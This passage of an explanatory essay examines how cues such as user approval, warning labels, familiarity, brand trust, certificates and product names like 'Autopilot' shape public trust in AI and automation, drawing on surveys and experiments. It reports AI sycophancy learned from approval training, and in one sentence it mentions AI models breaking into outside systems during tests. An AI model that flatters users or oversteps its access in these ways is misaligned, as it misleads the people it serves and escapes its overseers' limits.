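When some versions of an AI model are much better than others, user approval is a good guide to their safety. But developers may fix the obvious mistakes, which leaves fewer differences in quality for users to notice. If they also train directly on approval, the model may learn to flatter users more. A developer who then picks the most popular version will tend to pick a more dangerous one if flattery is harmful. Even if flattery is harmless, popularity is a much weaker guide to quality than it was before.

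Cheng and colleagues think that commercial incentives make this worse, because agreeable chatbots bring users back. Their participants said they would be about 13 per cent more likely to return to the flattering chatbot, but the experiments did not track whether they did. OpenAI withdrew a popular update within days, which shows that companies sometimes act against such incentives, at least once a problem becomes obvious. A gradual increase in flattery over several updates might be harder to spot.

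### Warning labels

One proposed remedy is to add a cue that counteracts flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

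- The basic label identified the chatbot as an AI, not a human.
- The sycophancy label added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label added to this that such behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label, the kind legislators have concentrated on, had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two stronger labels lowered trust slightly. The table shows their effects compared with no label, in standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between people's answers), with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

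| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

Even the largest of these effects is small. A drop of 0.18 standard deviations means that about 57 per cent of people who saw the label trusted the chatbot less than the average person who did not see it. If the label had no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

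Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. The first claim is well supported, but the evidence for the second is less clear. Trust in the chatbot's ability fell by 0.11, which is statistically significant, while people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09, which is not, yet the two effects are almost the same size. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. Of the four results for influence in the table, only the impact label's effect on willingness to make amends clearly rules out a benefit that large. The labels may therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence a little, but the experiment provides no evidence that they reduced it much.

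Ibrahim and colleagues suggest reasons why warning labels might not work. People who saw the labels still felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot, and flattery may work through those feelings rather than through a considered judgement of the chatbot's reliability. People also tend to think others are easier to fool than they are, so they may accept a general warning without applying it to themselves.

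Under the lens model, a general warning also has a weakness, because a label that every chatbot carries cannot help anyone tell a flattering chatbot from a candid one. It might lower trust in both. The experiment could not test this, because every participant talked to the flattering version. A label would be more informative if it showed how often that particular chatbot sides with users whom other people judge to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits before release, which could produce such a figure. Customers would still have to notice and understand it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend changing the chatbot itself, such as by having it ask about the other person's side of a conflict before it takes a view.

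## Familiarity and repeated use

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day gets used to its name and manner, and sees that on most days nothing goes wrong. This will probably change how much she trusts it, but the change may have little to do with how safe the chatbot is.

### What "familiar" can mean

People call a system familiar when they have heard of it, have used it, or understand how it works. Far more people have heard of AI products than use them. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* reports that in May 2026, 57 per cent of Americans had heard of Meta AI and 17 per cent actively used it. Understanding is harder to measure because pollsters usually ask people to rate their own. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024, but it did not test their knowledge.

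A person learns nothing about a chatbot's safety from hearing its name. When she uses it, she learns about the mistakes she notices. Understanding the chatbot can also help her predict mistakes she has not seen yet, for example if she knows that it can invent a source that looks real.

### Mere exposure

Repeated exposure alone can make people like something more. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese characters and photographs of faces, repeating some items more often than others. People gave higher ratings to the items they had seen more often, although they had learned nothing else about them. Zajonc explained this "mere-exposure effect" by proposing that people are wary of new things and relax when nothing bad happens.

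Repeated exposure has a modest effect on liking. A 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found a correlation of 0.26 between the two, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with repetition and then falls. The 1989 analysis placed the peak at about 10 to 20 exposures, which a daily chatbot user passes within a month.

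Exposure also seems to work by making one thing stand out from others. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, compared earlier experiments in which people saw a Chinese character nine times. On a scale from −3 to +3, its average rating was 0.77 when people saw the other characters only three times, but −0.02 when they saw others 243 times. Those experiments differed in other ways, but Mrkva and Van Boven found a similar result when they varied the frequencies in their own experiments. They also found that exposure makes opinions more extreme, so it should do less to improve opinions of things people already dislike. Putting an AI button in every app may therefore win over few people who resent AI.

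These experiments measured how much people liked things such as Chinese characters, with nothing at stake for the participants, so it is uncertain how much of the effect carries over to trust in AI. Across the 11 AI brands in Morning Consult's data, awareness and reputation have a correlation of about 0.8. This is consistent with mere exposure, but good products also become well known, and Apple Intelligence has a better reputation than Meta AI although half as many people have heard of it.

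### Why users trust AI more than non-users do

People who use AI usually think better of it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that 62 per cent of all respondents viewed AI favourably, compared with 71 per cent of daily users.

People who already trust AI are quicker to start using it, so trust can be much higher among users than non-users even if using AI has no effect on trust. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people trust AI, and that using it doesn't change this. At first, 320 of the people who trust AI use it, along with 180 of the 600 who don't, so 64% of users trust it, compared with 16% of non-users. If employers then start to require AI, and the number of users who don't trust it rises to 420, the share of users who trust it falls to about 43%, although nobody's opinion has changed.

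| | Users | Share of users who trust AI | Non-users | Share of non-users who trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 64% | 500 | 16% |
| After | 740 | 43% | 260 | 31% |

Before the change, users are four times as likely as non-users to trust AI, although use has no effect on trust. Afterwards, trust is 21 points lower among users and 15 points higher among non-users. Nobody has changed their mind, but the two groups now contain different people, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that experience is putting people off AI.

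Researchers could give a random half of a group access to an AI system and compare the two halves' trust months later. This would show whether using the system changes trust, or whether people who already trust it are more likely to use it. They could also interview the same people before and after they start using it, though other events might change their trust in the meantime. Most published evidence comes from surveys instead. Of the 251 studies that Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, nearly 60 per cent were surveys and 12 per cent were survey experiments, which typically vary what people read rather than how long they have used a system.

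### Trust and contempt

Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, argue that familiarity produces both trust and contempt. They asked 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 to rate their support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence, each on a four-point scale.

In 2020 Horowitz and colleagues also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People earned up to three points for using AI, including through services that recommend films or music, and up to two for correctly answering questions about what counts as AI. Compared with low familiarity, high familiarity was associated with 9 per cent more support for autonomous vehicles, 10 per cent more for surgery and 6 per cent more for cyber defence, but there was no significant difference for weapons.

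Use accounted for nearly all of this extra support. People who did better on the knowledge questions were no more supportive of any of the four technologies, though Horowitz and colleagues suspect the questions were too hard. Getting a film recommendation teaches a person nothing about robotic surgery, so the extra support seems to reflect general comfort with AI more than a judgement about safety.

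They also asked about ride-hailing apps, because passengers have already handed the driving to somebody else:

| Use of ride-hailing before the pandemic | People | Support autonomous vehicles | Would ride in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 564 | 42% | 32% |
| A few times a year | 234 | 63% | 50% |
| A few times a month | 89 | 67% | 58% |
| A few times a week | 33 | 64% | 64% |
| Almost every day or more | 13 | 62% | 85% |

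Support is higher among people who use the apps a few times a year than among people who never use them, but it stays flat among more frequent users. If each ride built support, support should keep rising with use. The pattern fits better with the idea that some people are more inclined to try both new apps and new cars. Willingness to ride does keep rising with use, but the two groups that use the apps most contain only 46 people.

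The evidence that familiarity reduces trust is weaker. Horowitz and colleagues expected people to resist automation of tasks they do themselves, such as driving. People without a driving licence were slightly more supportive of autonomous vehicles than people with one (2.52 against 2.37), but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents were generally more willing to see the civilian technologies developed than to use them personally, which may be ordinary caution unrelated to familiarity.

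### Developers who use AI more and like it less

Programmers are a good test of what heavy use does to trust, since they use AI a lot and can often see when it fails. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. Opinion moved the other way, at least until this year:

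| Survey | Favourable view of AI | Unfavourable view |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72% | 6% |
| 2025 | 60% | 20% |
| 2026 | 62% | 22% |

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in the accuracy of AI fell from 40 to 29 per cent. Among people learning to code, it fell from 49 to 37 per cent. Some of the decline may come from the questionnaire, to which Stack Overflow says it added a neutral answer in 2025. But a neutral answer can draw people away from both sides, so it can't explain why unfavourable views more than tripled.

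The 2026 results look like a dramatic recovery. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87 per cent of respondents have some trust in AI's output, up from 31 per cent the year before. But the site had changed the answers on offer:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
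| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

The 87 per cent includes everyone who chose an answer beginning "I trust it". Someone who trusts a tool only when she can check its work is hardly making herself vulnerable to it, so the most popular answer is weak evidence of trust as defined here. Only 7 per cent would trust AI with important decisions. The favourability figures are easier to compare, and they suggest that opinion stopped falling in 2026 but barely recovered.

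None of these surveys used a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In 2026, Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use, so that year's adoption rate isn't comparable with earlier ones.

Developers have probably learned something from AI's errors. In 2025, at least 45 per cent reported their main frustration, which was answers that were "almost right, but not quite". In 2026, 67 per cent of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they know well, and only 20 per cent used it to deploy or run live systems. They seem to rely on it where they can catch its mistakes, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See describe.

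It is less clear whether developers' falling trust in coding tools was a correction. The tools improved between 2024 and 2025, so trust may have drifted below what their performance justified. But developers may have trusted the earlier tools too much, or begun to give the newer ones harder work. Distinguishing these explanations would require error rates on the tasks developers actually assigned.

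### Young Americans

Young adults in the US have also grown more negative about AI while adopting it. Among people aged 18 to 29, Gallup found these changes in a single year:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% |
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 62% | 75% |

Fear about jobs seems a likelier cause than bad answers, since someone who expects AI to take her job may fear it more as it gets better. Bad answers should have lowered people's ratings of AI's work, but between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI performs worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. These figures cover adults of all ages, so young people could be an exception.

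The poll also came before the July disclosures that AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, so those incidents can't explain the fall in trust. Young adults may have good reasons to distrust what businesses will do with AI, but their answers are poor evidence of how often a chatbot makes dangerous mistakes.

### When experience improves judgement

People learn from experience when mistakes happen often enough to notice, show up soon and are easy to trace to their cause. A programmer finds out within seconds when AI-written code won't run, and this happens many times a week, so she can learn which requests the tool handles badly.

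A programmer who regularly uses an AI coding tool may learn nothing about the security holes in its code. Code with a hidden flaw runs just as well as safe code, and if an attacker finds the flaw a year later, she may never connect it with the tool. Her experience could also mislead her, because every program that runs makes the tool seem more reliable in general. Similarly, someone who asks an AI about a mole may not find out for a long time that the advice was wrong.

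How a company handles personal data is even harder to observe from a chat window. In a Morning Consult survey of 302 Americans, 67 per cent found AI tools helpful, yet 53 per cent leaned towards thinking that the tools exploit their data. Users can judge helpfulness for themselves, but their views on data must come mostly from other sources, such as the news or a company's past conduct.

People can also give too much weight to visible mistakes. Everett and colleagues cite research showing that trust drops quickly after an algorithm makes an error, especially on a task that people consider easy. A user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may also lose trust in its answers about drug interactions, although the miscount is little evidence of how often those answers are wrong.

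### A thousand uses without a failure

Serious failures may be too rare for anyone to learn about from their own use. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n uses is 0.9999ⁿ:

| Uses | Time at three uses a day | Chance of having seen no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 month | 99% |
| 1,000 | 11 months | 90% |
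| 10,000 | 9 years | 37% |
| 30,000 | 27 years | 5% |

If a chatbot seriously fails once in 10,000 uses on average, about nine in ten people will see no serious failure in their first thousand uses, spread over nearly a year of daily use. With a chatbot ten times safer, 99 per cent will see none. If a user starts out thinking these two failure rates are equally likely, a thousand uses without a serious failure should raise her confidence that she has the safer chatbot from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent.

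Her clean record is better at ruling out a really bad system. If the alternative were a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 uses, the same record should raise her confidence that she has the better one from 50 to 71 per cent. All of this assumes she would notice a failure, and she might not notice a missed melanoma or a hidden security hole.

Rare failures can lead some users to trust a chatbot too much and others too little. Suppose a chatbot fails seriously once in every 10,000 uses, and a million people each use it 1,000 times. About 905,000 of them will see no serious failure, and 95,000 will see at least one. Going by their own experience, the first group would put the failure rate at zero, and most of the second group would put it at 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. If someone collected and combined all their records, the resulting estimate would be almost exactly right.

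## Brand names and institutional endorsement

Most people won't use a chatbot enough to learn how often it makes serious mistakes, so many judge it by its brand or a certifier's seal. This can be sensible, because a well-known company has a reputation to lose and can afford thorough testing, and a certifier can refuse to approve a dangerous product. But a brand or seal is a useful cue only if safer systems are more likely to carry it.

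### Trusted brands and safety scores

If brand names were a good guide to safety, people would most trust the companies with the best safety records. Nobody publishes comparable harm rates for AI companies, but the Future of Life Institute's index, in which experts grade companies' safety practices, is a rough substitute. The table compares the index's summer 2026 scores with Morning Consult data, reported by Laughlin, on Americans' trust in each brand in March and April 2026. The comparison is an original calculation from these published figures.

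| Company (and brand, if different) | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Net trust among people with an opinion | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +43 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | +16 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +31 | 2.66 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | +12 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
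| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | −10 | 0.65 |

Morning Consult's chart omits the share of people who trust xAI "a lot". The table's figure of 3 per cent is an assumption that makes the answers add up to 100.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. The rank correlation between net trust and safety score is about 0.64. It rises to about 0.77 among people with an opinion, because Anthropic moves up to second place.

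Six companies are too few to prove a link between trust and safety, although these figures look encouraging. If trust and safety were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation of at least 0.64 about one time in 10, and of at least 0.77 about one time in 20. A real relationship could also look weak in a group this small.

The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI are within a point of each other on net trust, but a survey of 2,000 people has a sampling error of about three points either way. Depending on their true order, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.77. Without DeepSeek and xAI it falls to about −0.1, so the apparent match comes almost entirely from those two companies, which are near the bottom on both measures. Americans may distrust DeepSeek because it is Chinese and xAI because of its founder, Elon Musk,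 and they could do so without knowing anything about either company's safety practices.

The choice of safety score matters less here. The correlation is about 0.70 using only the index's grades for current harms, the domain closest to product safety. The result could depend more on which brand is chosen, since net trust in ChatGPT was +18 in the US, twice the figure for OpenAI.

Anthropic has the highest safety score, but 73 per cent of Americans have no opinion of it. Good safety practices can't earn a company the trust of people who have no view of it. Anthropic and Meta AI have the same net trust, but more than twice as many people trust Meta AI as trust Anthropic, and more than three times as many distrust it.

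Leaving out people with no opinion makes Anthropic look better, but those who remain are probably unusual, since many may be customers or follow AI closely. If everyone else formed an opinion and split evenly between trust and distrust, net trust among people with an opinion would fall from +31 to +8.

Some people must base their opinions of AI brands on the parent company. Meta AI is the only brand on which most people who don't use AI have a view, which Laughlin attributes to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. In Japan, Google Search is the most trusted brand that Morning Consult tracks, ahead of Panasonic and Toyota, and Laughlin thinks this gives Google's Gemini an advantage. A company's record may be good evidence of how it will treat people's data, but a reliable search engine is weak evidence of whether a chatbot will give safe medical advice.

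Changes over time offer another test, because trust that follows safety should rise and fall with it. The Future of Life Institute published its previous scores in December 2025:

| Company | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 | Change in safety score, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | +6.0 | −0.07 |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek | −1.5 | −0.55 |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | −0.03 |
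| Meta | −5.0 | +0.22 |
| xAI | −5.5 | −0.52 |

The two sets of changes are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.03). xAI fell on both measures. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index while trust in Meta AI fell. Gemini gained more trust than any other brand, although Google DeepMind's score fell slightly.

This doesn't prove that the public ignores safety. The two periods overlap by only about five months, and news of better or worse practices takes time to spread. Some improvements are also hard for the public to see. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, but few Meta AI users are likely to read it.

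### A university's name on a chatbot

Comparing companies mixes the effect of a name with that of the product behind it. A German university provides a better comparison because its own chatbot and ChatGPT used the same model. For *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 of the university's students and employees between March and May 2025.

The university had built an interface with its own name, logo and colours. By default the chatbot sent questions to GPT-4o, which also ran ChatGPT at the time. The university had not trained the model further, and its only standing instruction told the model that it was a helpful assistant. The main results come from 116 people who used both chatbots at least once a month and rated each on five-point scales:

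| Average rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
| Fabrications noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 |
| Caution about fabrications | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 |

The effect size is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.73 means about 77 per cent of people trusted the university's chatbot more. Only the first three of the five differences are statistically significant.

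The university's chatbot offered other models besides the default, and 48 of the 116 people had tried them. Hannig and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 68 who had always kept the default and found the same pattern, so a better choice of models doesn't explain the result.

The lower concern about privacy was at least partly warranted. The university kept chats out of model training, processed data within the EU under its privacy law and restricted access to its internal network. About 87 per cent of these users had the free version of ChatGPT. But not all of them knew the details. On a five-question test about the university's chatbot, 22 per cent answered every question correctly and 15 per cent answered none correctly.

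The difference in fabrications is harder to justify. Hannig and colleagues gave both chatbots 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. The researchers suggest that the university's chatbot may fabricate more, but 50 questions are too few to show this, as the true gap could be anywhere from 7 percentage points in the university's favour to 31 points in ChatGPT's. On a second test, with 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was slightly better at recognising fabricated answers (72 per cent accuracy against 70), but recognising a fabrication is a different skill from avoiding one. The tests therefore give no sign that the university's chatbot fabricated less, though a small advantage is still possible.

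People may have noticed fewer fabrications from the university's chatbot than from ChatGPT because they asked it different questions. They used it almost entirely for work or study, but used ChatGPT for private purposes as well. They also used ChatGPT more often, which gave them more chances to notice fabrications, although frequency of use did not significantly change the result. ChatGPT also showed a reminder under every chat that it can make mistakes, while the university put its warning only on the login page.

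If the university's name caused the extra trust, people with more trust in the university should have shown a bigger gap between the two chatbots. Hannig and colleagues predicted this but did not find it. Each extra point of trust in the university went with 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT and 0.34 points more in the university's chatbot, and the difference of 0.07 could easily be chance. People who trust their university more seem to trust chatbots more in general, including one unconnected to the university.

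That result weakens the case that the name matters but doesn't settle the question. Hannig and colleagues aimed for 250 people who used both chatbots and got 116. With so few participants, the true difference could be as large as 0.23 points of trust. A logo might also work by making a chatbot look official, which could reassure people whether or not they like the university.

The study has two other weaknesses. Everyone rated the university's chatbot first, which may have affected how they rated ChatGPT. The gap in trust also did not appear when the researchers compared 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT. People may trust the university's chatbot more only when they are thinking about both, or the two groups may differ in other ways.

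To isolate the effect of its name, the university could give every user the same chatbot and show the university logo to a random half of them. If those users trusted the chatbot more or caught fewer of its mistakes, only the logo could explain the difference.

### Seals and certificates

A certificate should be more informative than a logo, because somebody has supposedly checked the system. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether certificates change people's trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scharowski and colleagues found that labels on AI systems raised trust, while a 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues found no effect. Research on shopping websites has also been inconsistent. One research group found that seals did not increase trust, and years later found that they did.

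One proposed explanation is that a seal stops helping once a shop looks trustworthy enough without it. In Fischer and colleagues' account, seals also do little for systems that look very untrustworthy, so they work best on systems between these extremes. The idea is plausible, but researchers can use it to explain almost any failed experiment after the fact. A proper test would put the same seal on good, mediocre and poor systems and measure its effect on each.

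Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested a much stronger kind of assurance. Ordinary testing covers only the cases that testers try. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has some property for every possible input. For a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money, the property might be:

For every customer x: if x is averse to risk, the adviser gives x a low-risk portfolio.

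A computer translates both the system and the property into logic, then searches for a customer for whom the system would violate the property. If there is none, the property always holds, which is a far stronger guarantee than any clean run of tests. But the proof covers only that property, so an adviser that always respects its customers' attitude to risk can still lose their money.

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers: a robo-adviser with no assurance, one with a certificate from TÜV (a German organisation best known for inspecting cars), one with a mathematical proof, or a certified human.

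| Adviser | Trust, out of 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly affected trust. The trust scores are precise enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 0.1 points from either. Trust in the robo-adviser without assurance was near the middle of the scale, which left plenty of room for it to rise, so the tipping point does not convincingly explain this result.

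Tausch and colleagues give more weight to the amounts invested, because the median was €15,000 higher with the proof than without it. But people tended to choose round numbers, so a few different choices could change the median a lot, and the differences between the three robo-advisers were not statistically significant. The proof's average effect could have been anywhere from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000.

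The proof did make people feel they understood the robo-adviser better. Their ratings of their own understanding rose from 2.95 to 3.30 out of 5, but nobody tested whether they understood it. Feeling that they understand it better without learning much could itself give people misplaced confidence.

The investment's outcome mattered far more. Later in the experiment, half of the participants learned that the adviser's investment had gained 10 per cent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain, so about 89 per cent of people who learned of a gain trusted the adviser more than the average person who learned of a loss. One investment's result depends heavily on luck, and participants had read that market conditions also played a part. They still relied heavily on this weak cue while giving almost no weight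 to a strong one.

Tausch and colleagues expected certified and proven robo-advisers to lose more trust after a loss, because people would expect more of them. They found no clear difference in how much trust the advisers lost.

The results of this experiment may not generalise. The money was imaginary, the explanation of formal verification was brief, and few people had heard of the idea before. The certificate also carried a disclaimer that it did not ensure the robo-adviser worked correctly. Companies that advertise a real seal rarely add such a disclaimer, and it may have cancelled out much of the certificate's appeal.

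Tausch and colleagues cite surveys in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used robo-advisers said certification was very important in choosing a financial adviser. People may overstate how much they care about certification, or may care only when their own money is at risk.

Even when people notice a seal, they can think it covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which an assurance seal on shopping websites raised people's expectations of the products, although it covered only business practices and security. Similarly, a data protection certificate for an insurer's chatbot might persuade a customer that the chatbot is also good at recognising heart attacks.

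Trust in a seal probably also depends on who issues it. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom work with AI, and showed them labels modelled on EU energy labels. The issuer's credibility was among the strongest influences on their trust, although they disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. One participant called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true", but members of the public can seldom check whether it is.

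Calling an AI system trustworthy seems to do little to change people's attitudes toward it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then answer questions about AI in cars. The wording made no significant difference to people's confidence in driving with the AI, how much they blamed it when things went wrong, or their overall acceptance of it.

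The groups differed on two of eight further questions. People who read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that it would be easy to learn and that it cares about their well-being. The first result could be a fluke, since with eight questions there is a good chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. The second is stronger, but the text had told participants that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so some may have been repeating what they had just read.

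### What "Autopilot" suggests to drivers

A product's name can be a specific claim about what the product does, unlike a vague compliment such as "trustworthy." The best-documented examples are the names of level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control a car's speed while the driver supervises.

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, surveyed drivers by telephone to find out whether the names of vehicle automation systems affect what drivers think is safe. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports that the survey covered a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. According to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*, interviewers gave the names of the systems but not the makes of car or any other information. Each person answered questions about two of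 five systems, chosen at random.

Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* gives the share of drivers who thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel:

| Name | Manufacturer | Think hands-off driving is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 48% |
| ProPilot Assist | Nissan | 33% |
| Traffic Jam Assist | Audi and Acura | 21% |

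*Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common* (Young, 2019) quotes the IIHS finding that more people considered each behaviour in the survey safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap while using it, according to Digital Trends. About 800 people answered questions about each name, so sampling error can't explain the large gaps between names.

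The survey also covered Cadillac's Super Cruise, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions. Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, yet more respondents thought hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. Their trust had poor resolution, since they ranked the two systems in the wrong order for hands-free driving.

Tesla objected that the survey did not represent its customers or people who had used Autopilot. The objection is fair for claims about Tesla owners, who may learn the system's limits from the car's warnings or from experience. But a name also affects people who are deciding what to buy or who borrow a friend's car. Another limitation is that many drivers had probably heard of Autopilot by 2018, so some of its lead in the survey may come from Tesla's reputation for advanced technology rather than from the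 name itself.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, concluded that Tesla violated state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that did not enable cars to drive themselves (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The agency also objected to a statement that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

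| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tesla starts using the marketing that the DMV later challenges |
| November 2023 | The DMV files its accusations |
| July 2025 | A judge hears the case |
| 20 November 2025 | The judge proposes suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days |
| 16 December 2025 | The DMV finds the names misleading but gives Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" |
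| 13 February 2026 | Tesla asks a court to overturn the finding |
| 17 February 2026 | The DMV announces that Tesla has complied and will keep its licences |

California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla has stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. The company had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The original marketing began almost five years before the case forced Tesla to drop "Autopilot".

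Tesla still disputes the finding, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The company had said in December that "not one single customer came forward" with a problem, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

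A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was confused, because a driver who wrongly believes his car can drive itself has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. The IIHS survey is better evidence. It suggests that the name "Autopilot" gave many drivers the wrong idea, but it doesn't show how many Tesla owners shared that idea or whether any of them crashed because of it. The DMV's finding doesn't show that the name caused crashes either, because a name can break advertising law without causing an accident.

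In a separate case in October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that customers in California could not sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, there was no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. That reason concerns who saw the statement, so it isn't evidence that the statement was accurate.

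### Advertising safety

In the Fortune article *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that a company can lose trust by advertising its safety, even if it really is careful, because a promise of safety makes people think about danger.

By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against adverts that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since any of these might make people imagine a crash. Pan Am broke with this tradition in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert whom Gioino cites says the disaster persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

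Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake. One of its television adverts showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he first took it for satire. Gioino thinks such messages reassure engineers, investors and corporate buyers, but lead the general public to conclude that all AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees and blames the public's negative view on the industry's failure to deliver enough of its promised benefits.

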